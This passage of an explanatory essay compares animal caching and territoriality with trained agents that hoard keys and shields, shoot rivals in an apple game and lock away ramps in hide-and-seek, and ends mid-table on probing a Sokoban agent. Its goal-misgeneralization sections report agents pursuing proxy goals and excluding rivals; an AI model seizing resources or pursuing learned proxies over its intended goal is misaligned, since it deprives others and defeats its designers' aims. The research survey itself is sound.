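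More recent experiments have mostly tested memory instead of planning. Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025), in *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, report previously unpublished data supporting the earlier finding that scrub-jays remember what they cached, where and when. *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) show episodic-like memory* (2024) tests whether jays can use details they had no reason to memorise at the time. Memory for past events might help a bird to plan, but the Plastic Caching Model has such a memory and uses it without planning.

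Reviewers still disagree about the original experiment. *Time in mind* presents it as evidence of foresight, while *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (2024) notes much disagreement about how to interpret such experiments. Brea and colleagues used their two models to design a new experiment that should distinguish between the models with a moderate number of birds. This would be more informative than another experiment whose result both models can explain.

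### What a sufficient simple model proves

The Plastic Caching Model shows that the results of these 28 experiments can be explained without planning, but it doesn't rule out that jays plan. The replay model accounts for the results about as well, and only a rule such as Morgan's canon would favour the model without planning.

The model's birds track their hunger for each food, remember what they cached and learn how worthwhile it is to cache each food in each place, which puts them at level 2 on the scale used here. A jay that plans would reach level 3, because it would predict how useful the cached food will be to it the next morning. Neither account includes a general category of resources or an estimate of the bird's overall power. The dispute over planning is therefore about whether jays look ahead to a meal, and both sides can agree that jays store food without any concept of power.

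Jays are a less certain guide to how an agent might learn to store things from scratch. They evolved a tendency to cache food, and the simulated birds start with it too. Caching is one of their basic actions, and Brea and colleagues fitted their preference for it to the behaviour of real jays. Experience changes what they cache and where, but the model doesn't explain how an agent would come to hide food in the first place.

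A learner without that tendency would have to put food away by chance, survive without it and later connect the meal to having stored it. Discounting makes this difficult. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, food that arrives 1,000 steps later counts for about 0.00004 of its value, so eating it now will almost always seem better. With a factor of 0.999, it counts for 0.37, so storing is better if the food will be at least 2.7 times as valuable later. Even then, the learning rule described for the corridor agent passes value back only one step at a time, so the agent might need to repeat the whole sequence many times.

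Simulated jays avoid much of this problem because finding the food brings back the memory of caching it, and the bird then adjusts the relevant weight directly, by an amount that does not depend on how much time has passed. An artificial agent with a similar memory could learn from a store it had made long before, again without looking ahead. But something would still have to make it store food the first time, such as random exploration, a reward for holding food or a tendency its designers built in.

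A trained agent could provide clearer evidence of foresight than a jay. Suppose an agent has never stored anything, and nothing in its design or training has favoured storing. It then learns, without going hungry itself, that food will soon run out, and it stores some at the first opportunity. A prediction of the coming shortage could explain that first store, but an inherited urge or a past success could not.

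## How do territories and the exclusion of rivals arise?

An animal that stores food secures what it has already found. It can also secure food that hasn't grown yet by keeping others away from the place where it will grow. The area it defends this way is its territory. Defending a territory looks more like seeking power than hoarding does, because it deprives rivals of the area. But some animals form territories without any information about where those territories are.

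### When defending an area pays

In 1964 the ornithologist Jerram Brown proposed that defending an area is worthwhile only when an animal gains more from having it to itself than it loses by keeping others out. Biologists call this economic defendability. In 1975 Frank Gill and Larry Wolf applied the idea to golden-winged sunbirds, African nectar-eaters that can starve if they go a day without feeding. *Modeling Resource Competition*, a set of teaching notes from the College of the Holy Cross, works through their figures.

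A sunbird uses about 0.4 kilocalories an hour when it sits, 1.0 when it forages and 3.0 when it chases intruders. It needs about 13 kilocalories a day. If the average flower holds *V* microlitres of nectar, collecting that much energy takes 7.74/*V* hours. Defended flowers are fuller because fewer other birds have emptied them, so the owner finishes sooner and can sit for the rest of the time. Each hour of foraging it avoids saves 0.6 kilocalories, and each hour of chasing costs 2.6 more than sitting. The bird therefore breaks even if its daily chasing takes

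$$T=\frac{0.6}{2.6}\times 7.74\left(\frac{1}{V_{\text{undefended}}}-\frac{1}{V_{\text{defended}}}\right)\ \text{hours}$$

| Nectar per undefended flower | Nectar per defended flower | Foraging time saved per day | Break-even chasing time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 microlitre | 2 microlitres | 3.9 hours | 54 minutes |
| 2 microlitres | 3 microlitres | 1.3 hours | 18 minutes |
| 4 microlitres | 6 microlitres | 0.6 hours | 9 minutes |

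Gill and Wolf found that sunbirds spent about 17 minutes a day on defence, close to the 18 minutes in the middle row. However, they took their figures for energy use from related species and general equations for bird flight, and did not measure it directly. A bird that chased for 17 minutes when the break-even time was 18 would also gain only about 0.04 kilocalories a day, which is a weak reason to hold a territory.

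A better test is whether the birds stop defending flowers when defence is no longer worthwhile. Gill and Wolf, in *Nectar Loss by Golden-winged Sunbirds to Competitors*, compared two summers in Kenya. In 1973, which was dry, some males held territories and lost about 8 per cent of their nectar to other birds. Males without territories, which they watched mostly in the wetter summer of 1975, lost at least 36 per cent. In 1975 these males obtained 2.7 microlitres per flower and would have obtained 4.4 if no other bird had fed there first. Under the earlier model, defence would have been worthwhile only if it raised the yield to 4.0 microlitres if chasing took 2 per cent of the day, or to 5.5 if it took 3 per cent. The birds generally left the flowers undefended, as Gill and Wolf expected. But 4.4 lies between the two thresholds, so the prediction holds only if the birds would have had to chase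 for nearly 3 per cent of the day, as the 17 minutes would suggest.

Energy doesn't explain every territory. In *Economics of Breeding Territoriality in Male Calliope Hummingbirds*, Armstrong found that defending food could not explain the males' breeding-season territories, either directly or indirectly. Those territories may have more to do with courtship.

A sunbird doesn't have to do this arithmetic. Defence is worth most when undefended flowers are nearly empty, so a bird that chased intruders whenever the flowers it had recently visited held little nectar would often start at the right time. This would need only a running record of recent intake, which is level 2 on the scale. The rule would need a second part for stopping, because territorial males' intake was lowest just before they gave up their territories.

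### Territories made of scent

To defend its territory, a sunbird must at least notice intruders and chase them. *Animal Interactions and the Emergence of Territoriality* (Giuggioli, Potts and Harris, 2011) presents a model in which territories form without any chasing.

Each simulated animal moves at random between neighbouring squares on a grid, leaving scent on each square that stays active for a fixed time. If it steps onto a square with another animal's active scent, it retreats to a neighbouring square without foreign scent. As the marks accumulate, each animal becomes confined to an area surrounded by its neighbours' scent. Its territory at any moment is the set of squares where its own scent is still active.

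The boundaries move because an animal that strays across one leaves its own mark before it retreats. The owner renews its claim to the square if it returns before its old mark expires; otherwise the square passes to the neighbour. If scent lasted forever, the boundaries would never move, and if it vanished at once, an animal's territory would be only the square it stood on.

The average size of a territory depends on how many animals share the ground. How firmly an animal can hold a territory of that size depends on whether it can return to the edges before its scent marks fade. An animal moving at random along a line takes about 400 steps on average to cross a 20-square stretch, and about 1,600 to cross one twice as long, because the time grows with the square of the distance. If scent lasts 1,000 steps, the average round trip is short enough to keep the marks fresh on the shorter stretch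 (800 steps) but not on the longer one (3,200 steps).

In two dimensions, simulations fit a simple formula, which Potts and Lewis (2014) give in their review *How do animal territories form and change?*:

$$K=\alpha D\,e^{-\beta D\rho T}$$

*K* measures how much the boundaries move, *D* measures how quickly the animals spread out, ρ is the number of animals per unit of area, and *T* is how long scent stays active. The constants α and β come from the simulations. Boundary movement falls exponentially as scent lasts longer relative to 1/(*D*ρ), which is roughly the time an animal needs to get around its territory.

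The simulated territories differ in size, and small ones get squeezed between larger neighbours, although all the animals follow the same rule on uniform ground. The model contains no food. Its animals are at level 1, because they respond only to fresh foreign scent. The information about who holds which square is on the ground rather than inside any animal, so it doesn't count as a representation here. An animal affects its rivals only by leaving marks that they avoid. But Giuggioli and colleagues built that avoidance into the rule, so the model cannot explain why real animals keep away from a stranger's scent.

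They tested the model with radio-tracking data from red foxes in Bristol, where food was plentiful. From the foxes' movements and the overlap between their ranges, they worked out how long scent would have to stay active. A one-dimensional version gave a time close to the three or four days that neighbours took to occupy a territory after all its residents died of mange. The two-dimensional version gave a comparable time only if the foxes also spent extra time marking along the boundary. Real foxes probably do this, which would mean they do more than wander at random and retreat.

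### How well the models describe real animals

In the simplest model of wolf packs that Potts and Lewis describe, two packs leave scent marks, and each heads back towards its den when it meets the other's marks. This alone produces separate territories. If the wolves also mark more heavily where they find foreign scent, marks become densest near the territories' edges and an empty buffer zone can open between the packs. Researchers have observed both patterns in Minnesota. Once they include terrain and prey, similar models fit the ranges of coyotes in Yellowstone.

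These models place each pack's den in advance, and Giuggioli and colleagues object that this settles part of the outcome before the simulation starts. *Territorial Dynamics and Stable Home Range Formation for Central Place Foragers* (Potts, Harris and Giuggioli, 2012) added a pull towards a fixed point, such as a den, to the random walk. The boundaries kept moving but stayed within stable limits, whereas without the pull the area an animal used kept growing slowly. Such an animal needs some way of finding its den, but no map of its borders. *Towards transient space-use dynamics* (Tao, Giunta and colleagues, 2025) returned to the scent model without assuming that territories ever settle, though its animals also have fixed centres.

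Researchers have also applied these equations to street gangs in Los Angeles, with rivers and freeways in place of hills. Gang members know what a territory is, so a good fit to the equations doesn't show that individuals lack that knowledge.

It is also uncertain how well the models fit, because according to Potts and Lewis, researchers typically establish which of several models fits best without measuring how closely it matches the real pattern. The models also leave out fights and ritual displays. In some birds, neighbouring flocks meet at a particular place on their border and display aggressively, and the outcome may decide whether one gains ground. Birds may also avoid an area several days after hearing a rival call from it. A call leaves no mark on the ground, so the bird itself must retain something about the place.

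### Territories that are learned

In *A Learning-Based Model of Territory Establishment* (1999), Judy Stamps and V. V. Krishnan explain how territories form mainly through learning. In their model, animals settling in a new area tend to return to places where they have done well and avoid places where they have lost fights.

For example, suppose two lizards visit two equally good bushes. Each starts with a value of 0 for both bushes, adds 1 after a good visit, subtracts 3 after losing a fight, and goes to whichever bush it values more. They happen to meet at the left bush, and the first lizard loses. It now values that bush at −3, so it tries the right one, has a good visit and keeps returning there. The winner keeps returning to the left bush. Each now has a bush to itself, although neither has learned anything about the other or about where a border runs. (The numbers are invented, and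 the published model is richer than this.)

These lizards are at level 2, because places have acquired values for them. When a neighbour dies, the simulated foxes move in soon after its scent has lapsed, but the lizard that lost its fight would go on avoiding the left bush until it happened to try it again. Real animals may well use both mechanisms, and a lost fight could teach some of them to avoid a particular scent.

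Potts and Lewis note that models of how animals first establish territories have considered what animals lose by moving and interacting, but they knew of none that followed individual movements and encounters in detail. The learning account is therefore less closely tied to tracking data than the scent models.

### An agent that could remove its rivals

Trained agents can also come to hold territory. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, placed 12 agents in a grid world where they earned reward for collecting apples. An empty spot could grow a new apple only if there were other apples within two squares. The chance per step was 1 per cent with one or two apples nearby, 5 per cent with three or four, and 10 per cent with more. Once an area had no apples left, none grew back until the game restarted.

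The agents discounted rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. If the number of apples nearby stays the same, the next apple to grow on an empty spot is worth about 0.50 of an apple eaten now at the lowest growth rate, 0.83 at the middle rate and 0.91 at the highest. An agent therefore has good reason to leave some apples unpicked, provided nobody else takes them. An agent that trained alone on a small map learned to harvest almost as well as possible without exhausting the supply.

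In the group, every agent could also fire a beam that removed anyone in its path for 25 steps. There was no reward for firing it and no penalty for being hit. For about the first 900 games the agents mostly ignored the beam, and apples stayed plentiful. The agents then became so efficient at collecting that they stripped the map, and at the worst point they gathered less than half as many apples per game as when they had moved at random. The harvest recovered from about game 1,500 because the agents had learned to shoot one another when apples were scarce. With fewer agents on the map at any time, the apples could regrow without any agent having to show restraint for the sake of the group.

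Perolat and colleagues then let only one of the 12 agents use the beam. It learned to stay in one part of the map and shoot agents that entered. It generally kept a healthy stock of apples there, while the other 11 exhausted the rest of the map. It also collected more apples than they did, despite covering less ground.

The researchers gave this agent a weapon that none of its rivals had, in a world where apples regrow only if some are left unpicked. The agent learned where to stay, when to fire and how many apples to leave, using a model-free algorithm and a small network of two hidden layers with 32 units each. It chose every action from its current view, which extended 20 squares ahead. It had no memory of where its territory was, so it must have relied on what it could see to stay there. In this respect it resembles the simulated foxes, although its responses were learned and it actively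 removed its rivals.

When all the agents had the beam, the layout of the map affected how unequal they became. In walled regions with a single entrance, the first agent to learn to keep others out took most of the apples for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally rich, but not if one was richer. Where regions had several entrances or no walls, learning first brought no lasting advantage. This is close to Brown's point that an area must be easy enough to defend.

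Agents may also hold a patch without any means of excluding others. *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) extended the apple game to thousands of agents that received no reward. Each agent gained energy by eating, died if its energy ran too low, and otherwise produced offspring with slightly altered networks. Some agents evolved to stay near a patch and let it regrow. When the researchers tested 50 evolved agents separately, nine ate less readily where food was dense than where it was sparse. Agents that fed sparingly when alone ate more when others came into view. The behaviour was fragile. Three of the five simulations ended in collapse, and the detailed analysis comes from one of the other two.

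### Locking away the ramps

In 2019 the AI company OpenAI published an experiment in which two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated world of walls, boxes and ramps. The hiders received a reward of 1 while all of them were hidden from the seekers and −1 while any of them was visible. The seekers received the opposite. Each game began with a period in which the seekers could not move, the hiders had time to prepare, and neither team received any reward. Agents were also penalised for straying too far from the play area. They received no other rewards, so they gained nothing directly from touching an object.

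Six strategies appeared in turn. The seekers first learned to chase and the hiders to run away. The hiders then learned to build shelters by pushing boxes into place and locking them. In response, the seekers learned to push ramps against the walls and climb over. The hiders then learned to use the preparation period to put the ramps out of reach or lock them in place. Much later, the seekers discovered that they could climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, which OpenAI had not planned. Finally, the hiders learned to lock the boxes too, before the seekers could move.

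By the fourth strategy, the hiders were spending effort on objects they didn't need, only to stop their opponents from using them, which an observer might well call a struggle over resources. But OpenAI had made this exclusion easy by letting agents lock objects so that only their own team could unlock them. The agents also received information about each object separately, so they didn't have to learn to pick objects out of an image.

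The competition still mattered. When OpenAI trained other agents in the same world to seek out situations they had rarely encountered, those agents moved the objects around without apparent purpose, while the hide-and-seek agents built shelters.

OpenAI then tested whether the hide-and-seek agents could use their skills on other tasks, comparing them with agents trained to explore and agents with no prior training. The hide-and-seek agents did better on many of the tasks, but not dramatically, and they didn't learn much faster. They could place boxes precisely to build a shelter during a game, but could not use that skill elsewhere after only a little further training. OpenAI suggests that the skills were too entangled with one another to adapt easily.

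This is only weak evidence against the agents having a general concept of what boxes are for, because the tests used new goals, and an agent could know what a box does and still need practice to pursue a different reward. This experiment and the apple game are both early results from specialised agents, and neither shows what a more capable agent would learn in the same world.

### Does excluding a rival require knowing what it can do?

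An agent that removes a rival gains a little social power because the rival can then do less, but the agent may have no information about the rival's abilities. In the apple game, each agent saw itself as blue and the others as red. For the agent with the beam, firing at a red shape near the apples tended to leave more apples to collect, and this was enough to raise the learned value of firing. All of its rivals could eat apples and none could fire back, so training gave it no reason to tell them apart. It also had no memory, so it couldn't have kept track of what a particular rival had done earlier in the game.

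The hiders did have a memory, and their case is less clear. They started locking ramps only after the seekers had begun to climb them. Learning from reward would produce this order, because until then an unlocked ramp had never made the hiders lose. But hiders that could predict the seekers' behaviour would also have waited, since there was no point in locking ramps that nobody used. OpenAI also let the value function use information about hidden objects and agents during training, so some of what the system learned about opponents may have been stored in a part that did not choose the moves.

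An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by changing the seekers' abilities. Trained hiders could first watch new seekers try to climb a ramp and fail, in a session without rewards. In the next game, hiders that had only learned that locked ramps are good would still lock them. Hiders that used information about what their opponents could do would leave the ramps unlocked, at least if locking them took time they needed for something else.

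Some animals do seem to assess a rival before they fight. The notes from the College of the Holy Cross describe how red deer stags competing for breeding areas first roar at each other, then walk side by side, and lock antlers only if neither withdraws. Serious fights tend to happen when the two are closely matched or have misjudged each other. A stag that leaves after the roaring has responded to a sign of the other's strength, which neither the simulated foxes nor the agent with the beam had to do. But this is still information about one opponent in one kind of contest, and the stag, like a baboon that keeps track of rank, can use it without estimating what else its rival could achieve.

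## Why do learners collect things that are useful only as means?

OpenAI's hiders got no reward for locking a ramp, and the agent in the corridor game described at the start gets none for picking up a key. A model-free learner can still learn to do such things reliably, because it assigns part of a reward's value to whatever regularly comes before it.

Suppose the corridor agent, using the same learning rule as before, fetches the key and opens the chest in every game. Its estimates then grow like this:

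| After game | Before the key | Key just picked up | At the chest, with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.999 |
| Limit | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the third game, for example, the estimate for having just picked up the key moves halfway from 0.225 towards 0.9 × 0.75, to 0.45. The reward enters only the last column, and the agent builds the other estimates from one another. The calculation includes no information about what a key is for, so the numbers would be the same if the left room held a hat instead and wearing it opened the chest.

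The values also fade in the order the agent learned them. Suppose someone empties the chest after long training, and the agent keeps making the trip. After two games without a reward, its estimate at the chest has fallen from 1 to 0.25, but its estimate at the start is still 0.81. A third such game lowers the estimate at the start only to 0.71. An agent that could predict what the key leads to, and had learned that the chest was empty, would not set out.

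### Conditioned reinforcers

A dog that has often heard a click just before getting food will learn new behaviour that produces only the click. The click has become a conditioned reinforcer, something with no value of its own that rewards behaviour because it has led to reward in the past. Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016), in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, argue that this process, helped by inherited tendencies, may explain how most or all non-human animals come to behave efficiently.

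Their model animal learns two kinds of value: *v* for taking action *B* in situation *S*, and *w* for the situation itself. When the action leads to a new situation *S′*, both values move towards the same total:

$$\Delta v_{S\to B}=\alpha_v\,(u_{S'}+w_{S'}-v_{S\to B})$$

$$\Delta w_S=\alpha_w\,(u_{S'}+w_{S'}-w_S)$$

Here *u* is the inborn value of the new situation, which is high for eating and slightly negative for situations that only take up time. The α values are learning rates. This rule resembles the corridor rule, but with a small penalty per step instead of discounting. Without *w*, the animal could learn only actions that lead to food immediately.

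Conditioned reinforcers can even lead an animal away from food. In an experiment by Cronin, pigeons could peck a red light or a green one. Pecking red turned on a yellow light, then a blue light, and then gave food. Pecking green turned on blue, then yellow, and gave no food. The pigeons chose green about 90 per cent of the time. Blue came just before food, so it had become valuable, and pecking green was the quickest way to see it. In a simulation of the experiment by Enquist and colleagues, the pigeon makes the same mistake if it cannot tell an early blue light from a late one.

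Objects can acquire value in the same way. In *Great apes can defer exchange*, Osvath and Persson (2013) offered two chimpanzees and two orangutans a choice of four objects, including a strip of bent metal. Neither chimpanzee chose the strip in 15 offers. The researchers then taught the apes to hand it over for a piece of banana, which took five to 14 trials. After that, all four apes reliably chose it over the other objects to trade.

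An animal may also become reluctant to part with a token. Keller and Marian Breland (1961) trained a raccoon to put a token into a box in exchange for food. It learned quickly at first, but then began to hold on to the token, and eventually gave it up only after much hesitation. Learned value explains why the token mattered to the raccoon, but not why it kept the token when depositing it would have brought food.

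Enquist and colleagues explain this by adding an inherited tendency to hold on to valuable things. In their model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β*v*), where *v* is the value the raccoon places on the action, and they set β to 3 for keeping the token and 1 for everything else. If the raccoon values depositing the token at 2 and keeping it at 1, it is e³⁻², or about 2.7, times as likely to keep the token as to deposit it. The tendency has no effect while the token is worth nothing, so the problem appears only once the raccoon has learned the task. In the wild, holding on to food usually benefits a raccoon.

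Value can spread along quite long chains of means. Young chimpanzees at Bossou in Guinea take at least three and a half years to become good at cracking nuts. They must pick up a nut, put it on a flat stone, pick up another stone, strike the nut and eat what is inside. Researchers saw beginners try about 40 different actions on nuts and stones, so there are 40⁵, or about 100 million, possible sequences of five. Yet the model learned the right one in about 1,500 attempts. Most of its mistakes did not send it back to the beginning, and it occasionally got an open nut without any work, as young chimpanzees do when they steal from their mothers. Open nuts gained value first, then the earlier steps. The value of holding an unopened nut fell at first, because the simulated chimpanzee could do nothing with it.

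### Animals that save tools

The same model can reproduce behaviour that looks like planning. Mulcahy and Call (2006) taught bonobos and orangutans to use a tool to get a reward from an apparatus. They then blocked the apparatus, let each ape choose between the right tool and three useless objects, and led it out of the room for an hour or, in one test, 14 hours. An ape that had chosen the right tool could use it on its return. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) gave ravens similar tests, in which the useful object was a stone to drop into a box or a bottle cap to trade with a person. In some tests, the ravens could instead take a small piece of food immediately. Both pairs of researchers concluded that the animals had planned.

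Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated 500 animals going through the training and tests of each study, using the two equations above. In training, dropping the stone into the box produces food, so the sight of the box gains value. Taking the stone leads to the box, so the stone gains value too. Lind set the large reward at 6 and the small one at 2. If taking the stone reached the full value of 6, the simulated animals would choose it over the small reward by e⁴ to 1, or about 55 to 1.

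The simulated animals chose the right object well above chance. The simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes, as in the real studies, probably because the ravens had more training. They had at least 35 practice trials with the bottle cap and a separate session where the useless objects never brought a reward. When Lind removed *w* from the model, it could not reproduce either study, and the simulated animals increasingly took the small reward.

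The model underestimated how well the ravens did with the stone and overestimated how well the apes did in Mulcahy and Call's last test. In that test, two new apes got a reward for bringing the tool back without having to use it, but they brought it back in only two of 16 trials. Mulcahy and Call saw this as evidence that the other apes had planned, because simple conditioning should have worked in both situations. Lind replies that the connection between tool and reward was less clear in the last test, which would also slow conditioning. Nobody knows what value the animals gave the objects beforehand, so it is difficult to compare the model with the data exactly. Lind concludes only that learned value could explain both studies. The model does not cover birds that specialise in caching, such as the jays that Brea and colleagues simulated.

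In a reply to earlier critics, Osvath and Kabadayi defined flexible planning as "making decisions about futures outside one's current sensory scope" in areas where the animal has no inborn predisposition. Lind points out that the model meets this definition even though it cannot imagine any future. The definition therefore does not capture the disagreement over whether the animal predicts what it will do with the tool.

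Osvath and Persson had already argued that an object's learned value cannot be the whole explanation. Dufour and Sterck had given chimpanzees a lot of practice trading a token, but the chimpanzees failed to bring it when the trade was an hour away. If its learned value had been enough, they should have picked it up anyway. In Osvath and Persson's study, with a 15-minute delay, one chimpanzee chose the metal strip in nine of 13 trials and traded it every time. A male orangutan chose it in 12 of 13 and traded it 11 times. A female orangutan chose it in 11 of 14 but never traded it, because the male took it from her each time. Osvath and Persson concede that the apes may have chosen the strip only because it had brought so many rewards. The failure in Dufour and Sterck's study does suggest that something more than learned value is needed, but that could be just the presence of a person who might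 trade.

A stricter test offers several tools that have earned food before, only one of which will work this time. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, taught crows to use a stick with a tube, a stone with a platform and a hook with a food dispenser. In the test, a crow saw either the platform or the dispenser with meat inside. Five minutes later, in another compartment, it could choose one item from the three tools, a ball and a small piece of apple. It could return to the apparatus ten minutes after that. The stick had earned the most rewards in earlier training on the same sequence of events, but it was always the wrong choice in this test.

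Three of the four crows chose correctly in seven, seven and nine of their ten trials, and the fourth in three. Guessing would give about two. A fixed value for each tool cannot explain these results, because the right tool changed with the apparatus. A learned link between each apparatus and its tool could explain them, if the crow remembered which apparatus it had seen. Boeckle and colleagues think an associative explanation is unlikely but do not rule it out. They suggest a test in which the apparatus is removed or destroyed while the crow watches. A crow that chooses a tool for its expected use should then take the apple instead of a tool.

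*New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems* describes a task with another step. Crows had to use a stick to get a stone, which would release food, while ignoring a tube that held only another stick. In the other condition, the stick and stone swapped roles. The crows could never see one stage from another. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a review of research on bird cognition, interprets their success as planning up to three steps ahead. If so, these crows were acting at level 3 on the scale used here when they collected the first tool, because they predicted its use. The apes and ravens in Lind's simulations may have needed only level 2.

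### Surplus keys and shields

Researchers know exactly which events brought a trained agent reward, so they can more easily see when it collects something for no benefit. The two classic experiments date from 2022, and each used agents trained on a single game.

Langosco and colleagues trained their maze agent with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. In a training maze with three keys and six chests, for example, every key will open a chest, so it always makes sense to fetch another. In a test maze with six keys and three chests, three of the keys are useless. Fetching them also delays the reward, but with the agent's discount factor of 0.999, a 30-step detour reduces the value of the remaining reward by only about 3 per cent.

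Besides gathering the surplus keys, the agent occasionally spent the rest of the game trying to collect the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already had. This suggests that the agent was responding more to how a key looked than to what it could do.

Key-collecting could arise because the agent learns to value keys, but this does not show that the learned value guides its moves. The part of the agent that estimates value is separate from the part that chooses moves, and the two can learn different things. Langosco and colleagues found such a difference in the game CoinRun. The value estimate was highest when the agent stood beside the wall at the end of the level, but when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there.

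In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) placed agents in a 14-by-14 grid that started with five apples, five shields and five monsters. An agent gained 1 point for each apple and lost 1 for each collision with a monster. If it had a shield, the collision instead destroyed the monster and used up the shield. Collecting a shield earned no points.

Agents trained on 25-step games nearly always had monsters around them, so collecting shields was a good policy. In 200-step test games, these agents often destroyed all the monsters early, then kept collecting shields and so missed apples, although they did shift somewhat towards apples. Agents trained on 100-step games had experienced the period after the last monster was destroyed. In the 200-step games, they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on that length, and once the monsters were gone they picked up shields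 about as often as an agent moving at random.

Information is also a means, and a system can keep gathering it after it has enough. Shah and colleagues prompted the language model Gopher with ten examples of sums that each required questions about the values of two unknown letters. Given a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher still generated a question about the value of 6. The spread of value does not explain this, because the behaviour came from examples in a prompt, not from training on reward. But the examples had the same gap as the 25-step games, because none of them showed a case in which no question was needed.

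*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a new version of the key game in which most training mazes have three keys and ten chests, and the rest have ten keys and three chests. Agents trained on randomly chosen mazes collected too many keys unless about one maze in ten had more keys than chests.

One reason is that rare mistakes barely lower an agent's average score. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1 and one maze in 100 has surplus keys. An agent that scored 0 in those mazes would lose at most 0.01 from its average, so training would do little to correct it. The alternative is to train on mazes where the agent has high regret, meaning that its score falls far short of the best possible. An agent that wastes time on surplus keys then gets more practice in the mazes where doing so lowers its score.

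When the researchers calculated regret exactly, the most flexible of these methods worked well even if only one maze in 100,000 originally had surplus keys. When they estimated the best possible score from the agent's own past results, the same method did worse than training on random mazes. Chests are scarce in the surplus mazes, so an agent seldom does well there by luck, and the method underestimates how much the agent could improve. How long an agent keeps over-collecting therefore depends heavily on which situations it trains in, even when the game and the reward stay the same.

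### Why a proxy can help a limited learner

Gathering keys is a proxy goal if an agent pursues it because it coincided with reward in training, though the designers did not reward it. Proxies can be useful, and Langosco and colleagues cite 2010 work by Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg, which found that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when trained on a different reward.

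The learning times that Enquist and colleagues derive suggest that learners collect things useful only as means because finding those things rewarding speeds up learning. Suppose a learner has ten possible actions and must get four right in a row to open a chest, and every mistake sends it back to the start. It needs at least 10⁴, or 10,000, attempts to learn this. If the first two actions lead to a key, and the learner finds keys rewarding in themselves, it needs about 10², or 100, attempts to find the key and, once it can fetch the key reliably, about 100 more to get from there to the chest. That makes roughly 200 attempts, plus some practice. Animal trainers do something similar when they reward the first step of a long routine before asking for the next.

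Evolution can give animals such proxies. Natural selection favours leaving descendants, but an animal that received no reward until it had grandchildren would learn very little. Animals are instead born with a liking for food, and perhaps a tendency to hold on to valuable things, as in the model of the raccoon. Learned value can then extend the liking to tokens and tools. The resulting drive to acquire things would work well in an animal's usual surroundings, even if the animal never connected those things with survival.

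A trained agent has no such ancestry, but its designers can add a reward for picking things up. The agent may also learn a proxy by itself. Langosco and colleagues suggest that their agent may have learned to gather keys because this gave more frequent feedback than opening chests. The 2010 result does not establish that agents learn proxies this way. A proxy reward can help a learner that receives one, but a network trained on the true reward will learn a proxy only if it is easier to learn and following it loses little reward during training. The key mazes met the second condition because every key was useful.

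### Stopping at enough

An agent that keeps collecting after it has enough may value the items for their own sake, or it may be building a sensible reserve. A squirrel, for example, cannot know how long the winter will last, so it should store more than an average winter requires.

This objection has some force for the shield agents. They could see the whole grid and their shield count, so they had the information that no monsters were left. But they had hardly ever experienced a game without monsters, and nothing had taught them that more would not appear. Suppose an unprotected agent would lose 3 points by the end of the game if a new monster appeared. An extra shield is then worth more than an apple if the chance of needing it is above one in three. Taking the shield could be a reasonable bet for an agent with none, but it would be a poor one for an agent that already had eight, since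 nine monsters would have to appear in a game that started with five.

A sensible reserve therefore has a limit, and the agent should collect less eagerly as its stock grows or the end of the game approaches. In Shah and colleagues' game, an agent could carry only ten shields, so an agent that went after an eleventh could not be building a reserve.

The objection is weaker for Langosco and colleagues' key agent because it put off opening the remaining chests until it had gathered the keys. An agent that wanted spare keys in case more chests turned up could first open the chests it had already found. It would get the certain rewards sooner and still have time to collect spares.

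An agent that stops collecting once it has enough does not necessarily understand what the items are for, either. The agents trained on 100-step games lost interest in shields once the monsters had gone, but they had learned over many such games that shields then earned them nothing. The agents that had trained with enough surplus keys may likewise have learned to assign keys a low value when few chests remained. An agent's first surplus is more informative, because the agent has not yet been able to learn from reward that extra keys are useless. If it stops then, but still collects keys when it needs them, prediction explains its behaviour better than habit does. If it keeps collecting, it may still know what keys are for but also like having them.

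The same test could be used with some birds. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* (2022) describes an experiment in which Goffin's cockatoos could use a stick to reach five pieces of food, one after another. Six of the eight birds kept hold of the stick between pieces. A bird might do this because it had come to value sticks for themselves or because it expected to use the stick again. Only a bird keeping the stick for its use should put it down after the fifth piece, when it can first see that no food is left.

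## What do trained agents represent about the things they collect?

Gathering surplus keys doesn't show whether an agent has any information about what a key opens. With a trained agent, unlike a cockatoo, researchers can also record the activity of the whole network and change any part of it during a game.

### Reading a state and changing it

The activity of a network's layer is a list of numbers. The usual kind of probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose two units have activities of 1 and 2, and a probe for "the agent is heading for the key" has learned weights of 0.6 and 0.8. Its score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, and a score above some threshold counts as a yes. The probe has to be simple, because a complicated one could compute the answer even if the network hadn't. As a further check, researchers often train a second probe on the agent's raw observations.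 If the first probe does much better, the network has probably done some of the computation needed to get the answer from the observations.

The next step is to change the activity. The smallest change that raises this score by 2 adds 1.2 to the first unit and 1.6 to the second. If the agent then sets off for the key, the state probably helps to guide its choice. If the agent's behaviour doesn't change, the probe may have found something that accompanies the choice without influencing it.

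Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, took both steps with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player must push four boxes onto four targets among walls and cannot pull them. The table gives each probe's F1 score (100 means no mistakes) and how often changing the state changed the agent's action as intended. The "best case" column counts a success if any sensible alternative worked.

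| What the probe reads | F1 score | Action changed, average | Action changed, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
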